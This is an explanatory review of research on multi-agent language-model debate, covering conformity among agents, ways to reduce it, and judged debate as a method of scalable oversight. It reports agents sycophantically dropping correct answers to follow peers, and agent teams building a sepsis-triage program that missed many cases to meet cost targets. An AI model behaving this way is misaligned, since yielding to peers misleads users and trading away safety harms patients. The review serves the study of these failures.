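The second failure is losing correct reasoning. Agents that held a right answer dropped it in the next round between 6.9% and 70.0% of the time, depending on the model and task. The highest figure is for Ministral on maths, and the other five are below 22%. Ministral's agents do not seem to have given in to the majority, since only 26.5% of them matched the most common answer and they agreed with one another less than in self-correction. Seeing reasoning about unrelated problems also hurt this model, so the long prompts probably confused it. Qwen's agents dropped 6.9% of their right answers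 on maths and corrected 18.8% of their wrong ones, so debate moved them towards correct answers, but less efficiently than working alone did.

The third failure is that teams vote down right answers given by their own agents. At least one agent in Ministral's teams gave the right answer on 53.0% of the maths problems, but the teams voted for it on only 20.7%, a gap of 32.3 points. This gap is a weak measure of the harm debate does, because it was larger in self-correction than in debate for five of the six combinations of model and task. Agents that work separately give a wider range of answers, and if ten agents guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 94% of the time.

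In 100 cases, Ministral's teams solved a maths problem by self-correction but not by debate. At least one debater started with the right answer in 96 of these cases, and most of the team did in 56. A vote before the discussion would have solved those 56.

Debate also used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Almost all of the extra tokens came from agents reading their peers' responses. On the exam questions, a single Qwen agent that could check its own work scored 66.7% using 619 tokens per question, while the ten-agent debate scored 60.7% using 17,401. Showing each agent the responses of two peers instead of nine cut token use by more than half, but debate was still no more accurate than self-correction.

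### Large groups that agree unprompted

In August 2026, news outlets reported that a thousand AI agents had started agreeing without being told to. The reports were based on *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024), which *Science Advances* published in 2026 under a slightly different title.

Each simulated group consisted of copies of one model, half assigned the opinion "k" and half "z". The program repeatedly picked one agent at random, showed it a list of the others with their current opinions, and told it to reply with the opinion it wanted to support. The agents had no memory, gave no reasons and were not told to agree. The prompt did call the others "your friends", but changes in wording had little effect on the more advanced models.

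The choices of nearly all ten models followed one curve. Let *m* be the share of agents supporting an option minus the share opposing it. An agent then picks that option with probability

*P*(*m*) = ½[tanh(β*m*) + 1]

where tanh is an S-shaped function running from −1 to 1, and β is the "majority force", the strength of the model's tendency to follow the majority. Suppose that 60% of the group supports k, so *m* is 0.2. A model with β = 0 ignores the others and picks k half the time. With β = 1, it picks k about 60% of the time, which leaves k's lead roughly where it was. With β = 3, it picks k about 77% of the time, so the lead grows until nearly everyone agrees.

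Complete agreement needs a β of about 2 in a group of 50 and about 3.5 in a group of 1,000. For most models, β shrinks as the group grows, so each has a group size beyond which its agents practically never all agree. The researchers put this limit at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000, the largest size tested. In groups of 50, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus agreed completely in all 20 simulations, while the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did.

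*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) attributes the limit to how well a model can read a long list. In its tests, narrow majorities became harder to detect as the list grew, but agents always followed a three-to-one majority, whatever the group's size. The original study found no major differences between models or list lengths on simple counting tasks, which conflicts with this explanation.

The agents choosing between k and z conformed, but they weren't sycophantic, because neither option is correct and they had no better judgement to give up. Following the majority is a sensible way to settle an arbitrary choice. De Marzo told Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, that the results "show a basic ingredient is in place" but don't show that agents can work together on complex tasks.

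A follow-up, *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026), replaced the letters with 100 pairs of real opinions, on which models have their own leanings. Groups of 50 copies of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, always settled on renewable energy over fossil fuels, even when most copies started out favoring fossil fuels. On whether to classify people by self-identified gender or by biological sex, groups that started evenly split chose self-identified gender, but when 90% of the copies started with biological sex, virtually every group stayed there.

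According to the fitted curves, the same could happen with more than 60% of the opinion pairs for Gemma and 30% for ChatGPT. Temporary pressure can also change a group's opinion lastingly. On the gender question, De Marzo and colleagues added 35 agents whose opinions never changed to a group of 50, and the group switched opinion and kept the new one after those agents had gone. They call such a group misaligned, meaning that it holds the opposite of the view it would reach from an even start. The view reached from an even start need not be true, but a group whose members lean towards a right answer could presumably get stuck on a wrong one in the same way.

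Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia (2026), in *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents*, used questions with right answers. Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, reports that models that excelled at a simple visual test when alone began giving wrong answers after seeing a group do so.

*Physics of Agents* (Zou, 2026) provides the main evidence on the other side. It studied more than 10,000 communities of agents that exchanged messages and revised their opinions. On mathematics questions, communication raised accuracy, and a model fitted to the results showed that agents with the correct answer influenced the others most. On political statements, which have no correct answer, opinions often drifted to the political right. One likely reason these agents differed from the k-and-z groups is that they read messages, which can contain reasoning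 to check, rather than seeing only a tally.

### Yielding or learning?

An agent learns from its peers if it changes its answer because of evidence, such as a sound argument or the agreement of reliable agents that worked separately. It yields if it changes for any other reason. Suppose an agent is 90% sure of its answer to a yes-or-no question, and its peers get such questions right 70% of the time. If one peer disagrees, the agent's odds of being right fall from 9:1 to about 3.9:1, and it should keep its answer. If three peers disagree and each worked independently, the odds fall to about 0.7:1, and it should switch. But if the three share a single mistake, as copies of one model easily might, their agreement is little more evidence than one peer's answer, and the agent should not switch.

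Experimenters can separate giving in from learning by changing something that has no bearing on the truth. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, showed 12 open models the same wrong answer from seven peers, on nine sets of questions. The models switched to the peers' answer 13.3% of the time. The researchers then told each model that it belonged to "Group Blue". When the peers were also in Group Blue, the rate was 16.4%, and when they were in "Group Green", it was 4.2%. The colours carried no information about who was likely to be right, so learning can't explain the difference.

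In Asch's experiments, one ally who gave the right answer cut people's conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. When Soffer and colleagues added a correct ally from the other group while a model faced a wrong majority from its own group, the model's conformity rose from 16.7% to 21.4%. An agent weighing evidence would have become less likely to follow the majority once somebody had given the right answer.

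Telling the models to reason step by step before answering halved the basic rate, from 13.3% to 6.7%, and narrowed the gap between the two colours from about 12 points to about 3. So at least some of the yielding happens when models answer without working the problem out. These figures are averages, and the models differed widely. When the peers had no labels, Llama-3.2-3B, a very small model, conformed 40.8% of the time, while no other model exceeded 17%.

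### Do stronger models give in?

Most of these figures come from models that were small or old by the end of 2026, and they shouldn't be read as estimates for current ones. The evidence on whether conformity shrinks with ability is mixed. GPT-4o-mini was more stable in debate than the weaker models beside it, but in the k-and-z experiments the more capable models followed the majority more closely. Bertalanič and Fortuna repeated part of their study with the larger Qwen2.5-32B and found that 95.4% of agents matched the majority answer, their highest figure. They suggest that sycophancy may grow with size. But better models also agree more often before they talk, because they are right more often, and that agreement would be counted as sycophancy on this measure. Bertalanič and Fortuna leave open whether models trained to reason at length behave the same way.

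In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) tested six much stronger models: GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, and Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model filled a gap in a sentence 100 times. One sentence, for example, was about whether the soup at a roadside café was surprisingly good or bad. The model then chose from a list of words, first alone and then after reading that up to ten other participants had all picked the same word. The researchers invented these participants and assigned them whichever of two words the model had chosen less often alone.

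All six models moved towards the group. When the group's word was one the model often wrote, a single participant raised that word's share of the model's choices by 22 percentage points on average, and ten participants raised it by 49. With ten participants, the increase ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. When the model had never written the word, a group of ten raised its share by 30 points if it was close in meaning to the model's favourite, but did not raise it if the meaning was distant.

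Rajasekaran and Vasileiou compare the first kind of shift to learning from others and the second to social pressure, though they don't claim that models feel any. Neither shift is a harmful flip, because several words can fit the gap and switching between good ones doesn't make the answer worse. The results suggest that a strong model will resist a group's answer when it judges that answer plainly wrong. They give less reason to expect it to resist plausible mistakes, such as forgetting the food in the venue problem.

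They also seem to conflict with Qian's finding, described in the previous section, that recent models almost never changed their final choice in debates about political and social opinions. One difference is that Qian's agents took a position before they read anyone else's, while each question in the word test began a new conversation, so the model had not yet committed to an answer. If that explains the conflict, having every agent write down its own answer first would make it somewhat less likely to give in. It might still drift gradually. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou suggest that a few agents could lead a strong model far from its own view through a series of small, plausible steps, but they did not test this.

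## Does telling agents to challenge one another help?

Telling agents to challenge one another can stop them from abandoning some of their right answers, but it usually raises accuracy only a little, and it helps weak models most. The wording matters a good deal, and asking an agent for a reason before it changes its answer seems to work better than giving it a disagreeable character. If an agent must always disagree, its disagreement doesn't show whether its peer is wrong. Other changes to a debate, such as hiding who wrote which answer, also make agents give in less often without making the final answer much more accurate.

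### Troublemakers and peacemakers

Yao and colleagues first ran debates without any instruction about agreeableness. Two or three agents, built on Qwen3-32B or Llama 3.3 70B, debated difficult exam questions (MMLU Pro) and common-sense questions (CommonsenseQA) for five rounds. The main measure was the disagreement collapse rate. This is the share of questions on which the agents did not all end up with the right answer, counting only those where they disagreed at first and at least one of them was right.

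Suppose two agents disagree on 22 questions, and one of them is right each time. After the debate they agree on the right answer to 3 questions, agree on a wrong answer to 9 and still disagree about 10. The collapse rate is (9 + 10)/22, or 86.36%. These counts are invented, but two Llama agents had the same rate on the common-sense questions. Continued disagreement counts as failure, so an agent that rightly holds out against a stubborn peer raises the rate as much as one that gives in. Two agents that settled every disagreement by tossing a coin would average a rate of 50%.

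The table gives percentages for debates without a judge. For the mixed pair, "one agent" is the better of the two models working alone.

| Group | Exams: one agent | Exams: debate | Exams: collapse | Common sense: one agent | Common sense: debate | Common sense: collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 Qwen | 66.5 | 66.6 | 62.7 | 85.5 | 83.6 | 81.7 |
| 2 Llama | 62.9 | 62.0 | 62.1 | 85.0 | 83.7 | 86.4 |
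| 1 Qwen, 1 Llama | 66.5 | 65.8 | 55.3 | 85.5 | 81.0 | 80.4 |
| 3 Qwen | 66.5 | 72.1 | 31.7 | 85.5 | 85.6 | 43.4 |
| 3 Llama | 62.9 | 65.2 | 36.6 | 85.0 | 84.5 | 49.4 |

Pairs of agents gained almost nothing from debating, and on common-sense questions they did worse than one agent alone. The two Llama agents scored 83.70%, against 85.01% for one. The loss is small compared with the collapse rate of 86% because that rate counts only questions on which the agents initially disagreed. Groups of three did better, especially on the exam questions, but the comparison doesn't include a majority vote without discussion, which could also correct a single agent's mistake.

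To connect collapse with sycophancy, Yao and colleagues had another model, GPT-5-mini, read the debates and score each agent from 0 (independent reasoning) to 100 (pure echo). Agents with higher scores abandoned right answers more often, with a correlation of 0.90. Part of this correlation comes from the scoring method, because the instructions tell GPT-5-mini to look for agents that changed their answers to match others. An agent that never changes its answer can't get a high score that way, and it can't abandon a right answer either.

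Yao and colleagues then gave the agents their eight personas. The troublemaker's instructions are to put accuracy and honesty first "even if it means disagreeing with the other agent's opinions". The peacemaker's primary goal is to please the other agents, even if that means sacrificing factual accuracy. The researchers tested every pairing, including agents with no persona prompt, for a total of 45 combinations with two copies of one model and 81 with two different models.

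Highly agreeable groups generally did worst. Two Qwen peacemakers got 81.98% of the common-sense questions right, the lowest score of any Qwen pair. The best settings usually mixed more and less agreeable agents. Groups of one Llama and two Qwen agents, for example, did best with one peacemaker and two troublemakers. Yao and colleagues recommend such mixtures, arguing that some agents keep the disagreement going while others let it end. In one exception, a Qwen agent and a Llama agent debating common-sense questions did best when both were troublemakers.

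The differences were also small. The best Qwen pair scored 83.87%, a quarter of a point above a pair with no instructions but below the 85.50% of a single Qwen agent. The best mixed-model pair scored 82.06%, about one point above its uninstructed score. Even these gains may be overstated, because the best of 45 or 81 settings will have scored well partly by luck. Character mattered more on the exam questions, where the gap between the best and worst settings reached 5.9 points for one pair.

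Pairing a peacemaker with a troublemaker does little to improve accuracy when both are copies of one model. If the peacemaker always gives way, the pair's final answer is the troublemaker's first answer, so the pair is exactly as accurate as one agent. For the pair to do better, the peacemaker has to yield more often when it is wrong than when it is right, and nothing in its prompt helps it tell whether it is right.

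Longer debates didn't help either. Agents' sycophancy scores were lowest in the first round and rose afterwards, so Yao and colleagues suggest stopping after two or three rounds. When a judge made the final decision, changing the judge's character in the same way made little difference to accuracy.

### What does an assigned dissenter add?

The troublemaker prompt only permits disagreement, but some debate systems require it. In a prompt from *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Reasoning* (2026), one agent defends an answer, and the program tells a second agent, "You disagree with my answer", then asks for that agent's own answer and reasons. The second agent receives this instruction whether the first answer is right or wrong.

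The obvious problem with telling agents to disagree is that their disagreement then carries no information about whether an answer is wrong. Suppose an agent gives 100 answers, of which 70 are right. A peer that is free to agree or disagree objects to 18 of the 30 wrong answers and 7 of the 70 right ones. Of the 25 answers it objects to, 72% are wrong, so its objection is a good reason to recheck an answer. A peer told to object will object to all 100 answers. Of those, 30% are wrong, which is the same as the agent's overall error rate. It is therefore a mistake for an agent to give way because this peer disagreed, or for a vote to count the peer's answer as an independent opinion.

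However, other agents can still check the content of an objection. In the venue problem, a dissenter challenging the wrong answer, 8, might point out that the first venue charges $5 a guest for food, and any agent can find that sentence in the question. A dissenter challenging the right answer, 10, has to invent a fault, and an agent that redoes the sum will find no error. Similarly, a judge can learn from a defence lawyer who would have defended the client in any case.

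Whether assigned dissent helps then depends on the agents that do the checking. Suppose the dissenter finds the real fault in half of the 30 wrong answers, and a checker recognises and corrects 80% of those faults. That repairs 12 answers. If the checker also accepts invented faults in 10% of the 70 right answers, it spoils 7, and the group gains 5. If it accepts them in 20%, it spoils 14, and the group loses 2. With the same dissenter and the more careful checker, a group that starts with 90 right answers loses 5, since it repairs 4 and spoils 9. So assigned dissent is most useful to groups that are often wrong but good at checking. That combination is rare in language models, because a model that can spot a mistake will often avoid making it.

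The evidence for the reply comes mainly from groups of people. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which a language model played devil's advocate to human teams that were predicting risks. The teams examined the information more carefully and, under the right conditions, made better decisions. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) found that counterarguments written by a model slowed agreement and prompted reflection. But when the rest of the group ignored those counterarguments, junior members felt there was less room for their own concerns. People in these groups could draw on knowledge that the model lacked, whereas copies of one model have much less to add to each other's knowledge.

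A more selective dissenter would avoid some of the harm. *Silence is Not Consensus* (2025) proposes a "Catfish Agent" for teams of agents discussing medical cases. It intervenes more when a moderator rates the case as difficult, and it adjusts the force of its objections to how far the group already agrees. The designers warn that overly aggressive disagreement can derail a discussion or obscure important evidence. Neither the difficulty rating nor the level of agreement shows whether the group is wrong, but the group is more likely to be wrong on difficult cases, so objecting more often there is more likely to help.

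Milder instructions have had smaller effects. *Persona Inconstancy in Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration* (2024), an early study of agents discussing their opinions, found that the agent that opened a discussion changed its mind less often when the prompt called for a debate than when it called for collaboration. Groups still often converged on the opening agent's view, though less often in debates.

### Asking for a reason before a change

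A developer can make it harder for agents to agree without thinking, instead of telling them to disagree. *DEBATE, TRAIN, EVOLVE* (Srivastava, Bi and colleagues, 2025) uses a prompt with three stages. Each agent looks for errors in its own reasoning, then criticises the solutions of exactly two peers, and finally gives an updated answer. If the answer has changed, the agent must include at least one step of reasoning that no agent has used before.

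A prompt telling agents to challenge one another cut the average rate of sycophancy from 28% to 13% among three agents working on GSM-Plus, a set of school maths problems altered to be harder. Across eight models, accuracy was higher than in an ordinary debate by an average of 3.7 points on GSM-Plus, 1.9 points on ordinary school maths and 0.7 points on science questions. This is probably the best result for such an instruction, but small models gained most of the benefit. On GSM-Plus, the accuracy of the small Qwen-1.5B rose from 45.8% to 53.7%, while GPT-4o's rose only from 78.1% to 78.8%.

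Requiring a new step has an advantage over ordering agents to disagree, because an agent with a sound reason to change its answer can easily supply one, while an agent that is only matching its peer has to invent one. But models can invent steps, and the program doesn't check whether the new step is valid.

A related prompt requires agents in medical debates to commit to named medical facts and state their position on each other's claims. *The Consistency Illusion*, by Wang, introduced the prompt after finding that debating agents came to agree more while their reasoning became less consistent with one another's. The prompt brought their reasoning much closer together, by 1.4 to 2 standard deviations. The agents therefore agreed on more than their final answers, but agents can still share the same reasoning and all be wrong.

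Srivastava and colleagues also used their debates, without an answer key, to train a single model to answer alone. The model practised on the same questions and earned 2 points whenever its answer matched the debating group's final answer, plus up to half a point each for good formatting and brevity.

After one round of this training, six small and medium-sized models scored an average of 8.9 points higher on GSM-Plus than before. Debate alone produced most of that gain. The trained models beat a three-agent debate by only 2.4 points on GSM-Plus and by about one point on average across five sets of questions. The practical benefit is that one trained model takes much less computation to run than three debating ones. A second round of training added little and sometimes lowered accuracy.

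The reward trains a model to give the answer its group would agree on. As long as the group is usually right, this works much like an answer key. But when every agent makes the same mistake, the model earns its 2 points for repeating it, and later debates between copies of that model will have less disagreement that could reveal the error.

### Hiding who said what

In an ordinary debate, the prompt labels one solution as the agent's own most recent opinion and the rest as other agents' opinions. In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) removed these labels and shuffled the solutions, so an agent could no longer easily tell which was its own.

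They added the labels to the counting model of belief from their earlier work. An agent may now add more counts for a peer's answer than for its own. Suppose an agent has 3 counts for its own answer and 2 for its peer's. If it gives both replies a weight of 1, the totals become 4 and 3, and it repeats its own answer with probability 4/7, or 57%. If it gives the peer's reply a weight of 3, the totals become 4 and 5, and the probability falls to 44%. The peer has offered no better argument in the second case. In general, the chance of switching minus the chance of staying is

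[(*b*ₚ − *b*ₛ) + (*w*ₚ − *w*ₛ)]/*T*

where *b*ₚ and *b*ₛ are the agent's earlier counts for the peer's answer and its own, *w*ₚ and *w*ₛ are the weights it gives to the two replies, and *T* is the new total number of counts. Between copies of one model, the first difference averages out to zero over many disagreements. Any gap that remains must come from the labels.

The gap between how often agents switched to a disagreeing peer's answer and how often they kept their own was often large. On questions from professional medicine, Qwen2.5-32B switched 80.0% of the time and kept its own answer 19.2% of the time. Without labels, those figures were 51.2% and 48.8%, so the gap fell from 60.8 percentage points to 2.4. Across five models and four sets of questions, the labels pushed agents towards their peers in 18 of 20 combinations. Both exceptions involved Mistral-7B, which was more inclined to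 favour its own answers.

One of the printed debates suggests that an agent may switch answers for reasons that have little to do with its peer's argument. The case describes a seven-month-old baby who drinks cow's-milk formula and still has watery diarrhoea after a bowel infection. The right diagnosis is a temporary shortage of lactase, the enzyme that digests milk sugar. A Llama agent got this right, while its peer also blamed milk sugar but chose the letter for fructose intolerance, a problem with fruit sugar. With labels, the first agent repeated its correct reasoning, noted its peer's suggestion, and switched to the peer's letter. Without labels, it compared the two solutions and kept the right answer.

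On the medical questions, hiding the labels cut the rate at which Qwen2.5-32B agents gave up right answers to wrong peers by 64.3%, but cut the rate at which they accepted corrections by only 14.9%. This should raise accuracy on disputed questions. For example, if agents had yielded to right and wrong peers alike 80% of the time, they would now yield to wrong peers 29% of the time and to right peers 68% of the time. Agents in these disputes would then end up right about 70% of the time instead of 50%.

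Yet overall accuracy hardly changed in any of the three models tested for it. This may be partly because many questions cause no dispute, and a majority vote among five agents settles some disputes correctly anyway. Choi and colleagues offer a different explanation. They prove that in their model, hiding labels doesn't change an agent's expected belief, because it changes the weight of each reply but adds no evidence. As in their earlier theorem, the proof assumes that agents ignore what a reply contains. The uneven effect on harmful flips and corrections suggests that the content of replies does have some influence on Qwen2.5-32B.

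Hiding identities also has a drawback when some agents are better than others. In a test with agents playing different roles, it reduced deference to a "doctor" and to a general assistant by a third each. This did no harm because the two roles were about equally accurate. But when agents can't see who wrote an answer, they can't use a ranking of their peers, whether by skill or by how easily they give in to users, unless the developer attaches the ranking to the anonymous answers. Doing so may bring back the deference that anonymity removed.

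### The order of speaking

The position of an answer in the prompt can also sway agents. Each agent reads its peers' replies as a list, and Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*, found that agents tended to adopt the answers near the end, whether right or wrong. In one test, on three selected questions, the list began with 40 agents that had the right answer, followed by agents with a wrong one. About 20 agents with the wrong answer were enough to change half of the outcomes.

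Placing the agents with right answers last raised accuracy by up to 24.4 points, but a developer who already knew which agents were right wouldn't need a debate. The researchers therefore designed a version that works without an answer key. It counts how many other agents share each agent's answer and puts the agent with the most support last. The table compares the percentage of logic puzzles ten agents solved with one round of debate to the result of a majority vote without debate.

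| Model | Vote | Ordinary debate | Most popular last | Right answers last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.4 | 87.2 | 89.2 | 90.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.2 | 70.4 | 72.0 | 81.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 54.0 | 41.2 | 50.0 | 64.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 86.8 | 76.0 | 85.2 | 89.6 |

Putting the most popular answer last worked better than ordinary debate for all four models. But for the two models that debate had harmed, it mostly recovered what debate had lost, and a plain vote still scored higher. This is expected, because the method uses the agents' tendency to favour the last answer to push them towards the majority. That helps when the majority is right, but makes a correct minority even less likely to prevail.

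### Rewriting the question

Some disagreements arise because agents have understood the question differently. *CONSENSAGENT* (Pitre, Ramakrishnan and Wang, 2025) presents a system that rewrites the question during a debate when most agents keep repeating their answers without agreeing, when they swap answers with one another, or when an agent adopts a peer's answer along with a nearly identical explanation.

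Swapping, in which two agents adopt each other's answers, made up 10 to 15% of the observed sycophancy. In the paper's example, Kristin takes her son Justin to visit her mother Carol, and the agents must say how Carol is related to Justin. One answers "grandmother" and the other "mother". After reading each other's replies, they switch answers and still disagree.

The system beat ReConcile, an earlier debate method that weights agents' votes by their confidence, on all six sets of questions. With three different models as agents, it scored 62% to ReConcile's 49% on puzzles about family relationships, and 96% to 93% on school maths. Sycophancy fell by 7 to 30%, partly because the debates were shorter.

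Much of this gain may not come from reducing sycophancy. The rewriting model had learned from examples that Pitre and colleagues produced with the answer key, choosing the rewritten questions that most often led to right answers. During the tests it saw only the original question, so it could not respond to what the agents had said. Its versions were about 100 words long, compared with 30 for the originals, and included advice on how to proceed. One original question asks whether it is ethical to put metal pieces into a washing machine. The rewritten version asks whether the person considered the damage to the machine, which strongly hints at the expected answer, "unethical". A single agent might also have benefited from the rewritten questions, but the main comparison doesn't include one that received them.

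### Putting one agent in charge

Agents working on a project together may fail to challenge one another because each sees problems as someone else's responsibility. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers.

In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000, and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 people, which brought the average cost to at least $1,445. The agents therefore had to choose between the two goals.

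Teams tended to sacrifice safety. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for a team's program than for a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but 1 to 5 points for two less capable models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

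The researchers then tried several ways to make the agents check one another. Depending on the setup, other programmers, separate reviewers, or the manager had to review and approve each piece of work before it was finished. None of these arrangements reliably closed the gap, even when the researchers prompted reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat helped some models on the sepsis task but was unreliable overall.

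Appointing a safety lead worked better. The manager made one programmer responsible for the safety of the finished system and allowed it to change any file. On the sepsis task, averaged across models, this raised the share of cases caught by an estimated 26 percentage points over the ordinary team. Using a single agent instead raised it by 24 points, and giving the team both a safety lead and a written safety specification raised it by 32. The lead and the specification together were also the most reliable option on the news task, where a safety lead alone gave uneven results.

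Records of the agents' work suggest why. Compared with single agents, teams less often tested the complete program, less often noticed that it was missing patients, and less often tried to fix the problem when they did notice. These three differences statistically accounted for 76% of the safety lead's benefit on the sepsis task, but much less on the news task.

Unlike the agents in the debates Wynn and colleagues studied, the programmers were not giving up right answers to please anyone. The safety score also doesn't measure truth, since a program that treated every patient would get a perfect score. Srinivasan and colleagues use the single agent's compromise as their standard because they regard it as the choice of a fully informed decision-maker, and their results come only from Claude models. But the comparison with peer review is relevant to debate, where agents also criticise one another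 and none is responsible for the final answer. The safety lead could run the whole program and see which patients it missed. An agent in charge of a debate's answer would need a similar test, which doesn't exist for many questions.

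## Does a judge who hears the debate end up nearer the truth?

Hearing a debate often brings a judge nearer the truth, but not reliably. Debate helps most when the debaters know something the judge doesn't and can back it up with evidence the judge can check. When the judge has all the information the debaters have, the gains are smaller, and some language-model judges become less accurate.

In judged debate, two agents argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. In the debates described so far, an agent could end a disagreement by giving in, without penalty. Here, an agent that gives in loses, so neither gains by agreeing with the other, but each has a reason to please the judge.

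### Narrowing a claim until the judge can check it

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed judged debate as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two agents answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information, and one agent's gain is the other's loss. After training, users need only the opening answer. Irving et al. hope the agent will have learned to give answers it could defend.

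In one of their examples, Alice and Bob debate where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge may not have thought of any of this beforehand, but can follow each step. The debate also stays short because it follows only one line of argument.

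Irving and colleagues' proposal assumes that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which would make telling the truth the best strategy. They present the assumption as a claim to test in each setting, but describe a debate about prime numbers in which it holds.

Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes up to 100. There are 25, but she has counted 91 as prime. The rules require her to split her total into two parts, and Bob picks the part he thinks is wrong. She then splits that part, and so on.

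| Alice's claim | Her split | Bob picks |
|---|---|---|
| 26 primes in 1–100 | 15 in 1–50, 11 in 51–100 | 51–100 |
| 11 in 51–100 | 6 in 51–75, 5 in 76–100 | 76–100 |
| 5 in 76–100 | 2 in 76–88, 3 in 89–100 | 89–100 |
| 3 in 89–100 | 2 in 89–94, 1 in 95–100 | 89–94 |
| 2 in 89–94 | 2 in 89–91, 0 in 92–94 | 89–91 |
| 2 in 89–91 | 1 in 89–90, 1 at 91 | 91 |

The judge now only has to check whether 91 is prime. It is 7 × 13, so Alice loses. The judge never counted the primes, and a dispute about the primes up to a billion would need only about 30 splits. Irving and colleagues prove that, with perfect debaters, a judge who can make only quick checks could settle any question in PSPACE, a very large class of problems that includes many whose direct solution means working through an astronomical number of cases. But the proof assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob always knows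 which part is wrong.

### The first tests with language models

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked judges to answer questions about a science-fiction story they could not see. The debaters could read the story and quote it during three rounds of argument, and a program marked each quotation that matched the text. The researchers compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. The table shows the percentage of questions that judges got right when choosing between two answers.

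| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48 | 54 | 76 |
| People | 60 | 78 | 88 |

A language model that could read the story scored 92.5%, so debate recovered most of the accuracy the judge lost by not reading it. More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, while more persuasive advisers made it less accurate. Letting human judges ask the debaters questions made no difference.

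Khan and colleagues point out that without verified quotations, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story, and the judge would have no way to tell. Human judges most often erred because the debater with the right answer had argued weakly, usually by choosing poor quotations.

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) extended the comparison to nine sets of questions, including maths, logic and science. Debate beat consultancy throughout. It clearly beat a judge answering alone only when the debaters had an article the judge couldn't see, and even then giving the judge the article worked better. On text questions where nothing was hidden from the judge, debate slightly helped GPT-3.5 as judge and made no significant difference to Gemini Pro 1.0. It lowered the accuracy of Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, and of Gemini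 Pro 1.5, which was judging debates between copies of itself.

Consultancy is easy to beat when the adviser has to defend a wrong answer half the time, so the researchers also looked at cases where the adviser argued for the answer it chose itself. Judges were then about as convinced by wrong advisers as by right ones, which resembles sycophancy towards an expert. Judges caught far more of the wrong answers when an opponent was present, though they also rejected somewhat more of the right ones.

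### Newer models and human judges

Later studies tested judges who started with false beliefs. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used claims about COVID-19. After a debate, people correctly judged 70.1% of the claims, and language models given personas correctly judged 78.5%. Debate's advantage over consultancy was largest for people who already held mainstream beliefs, who presumably had fewer false beliefs to correct.

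In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological developments. They arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, while the accuracy of those who heard a single adviser went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The improvement from debate is substantial, but it still leaves people less than eight points above chance. Combining several people's verdicts in a confidence-weighted vote brought accuracy to 65.3%. Having the judges discuss the debate with one another did not improve accuracy.

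Language-model judges gave mixed results. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts from six of them without any planted belief.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 79.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9 | 90.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3 | 47.5 |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma were statistically significant. Most of these models already knew the answers, so they had much less to gain than the human judges. Carro and colleagues therefore also instructed models to hold a true or a false belief. Among judges with false beliefs, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 13.1% to 8.1%. These figures are hard to interpret, because a model that keeps a false belief after the debate may be following its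 instructions.

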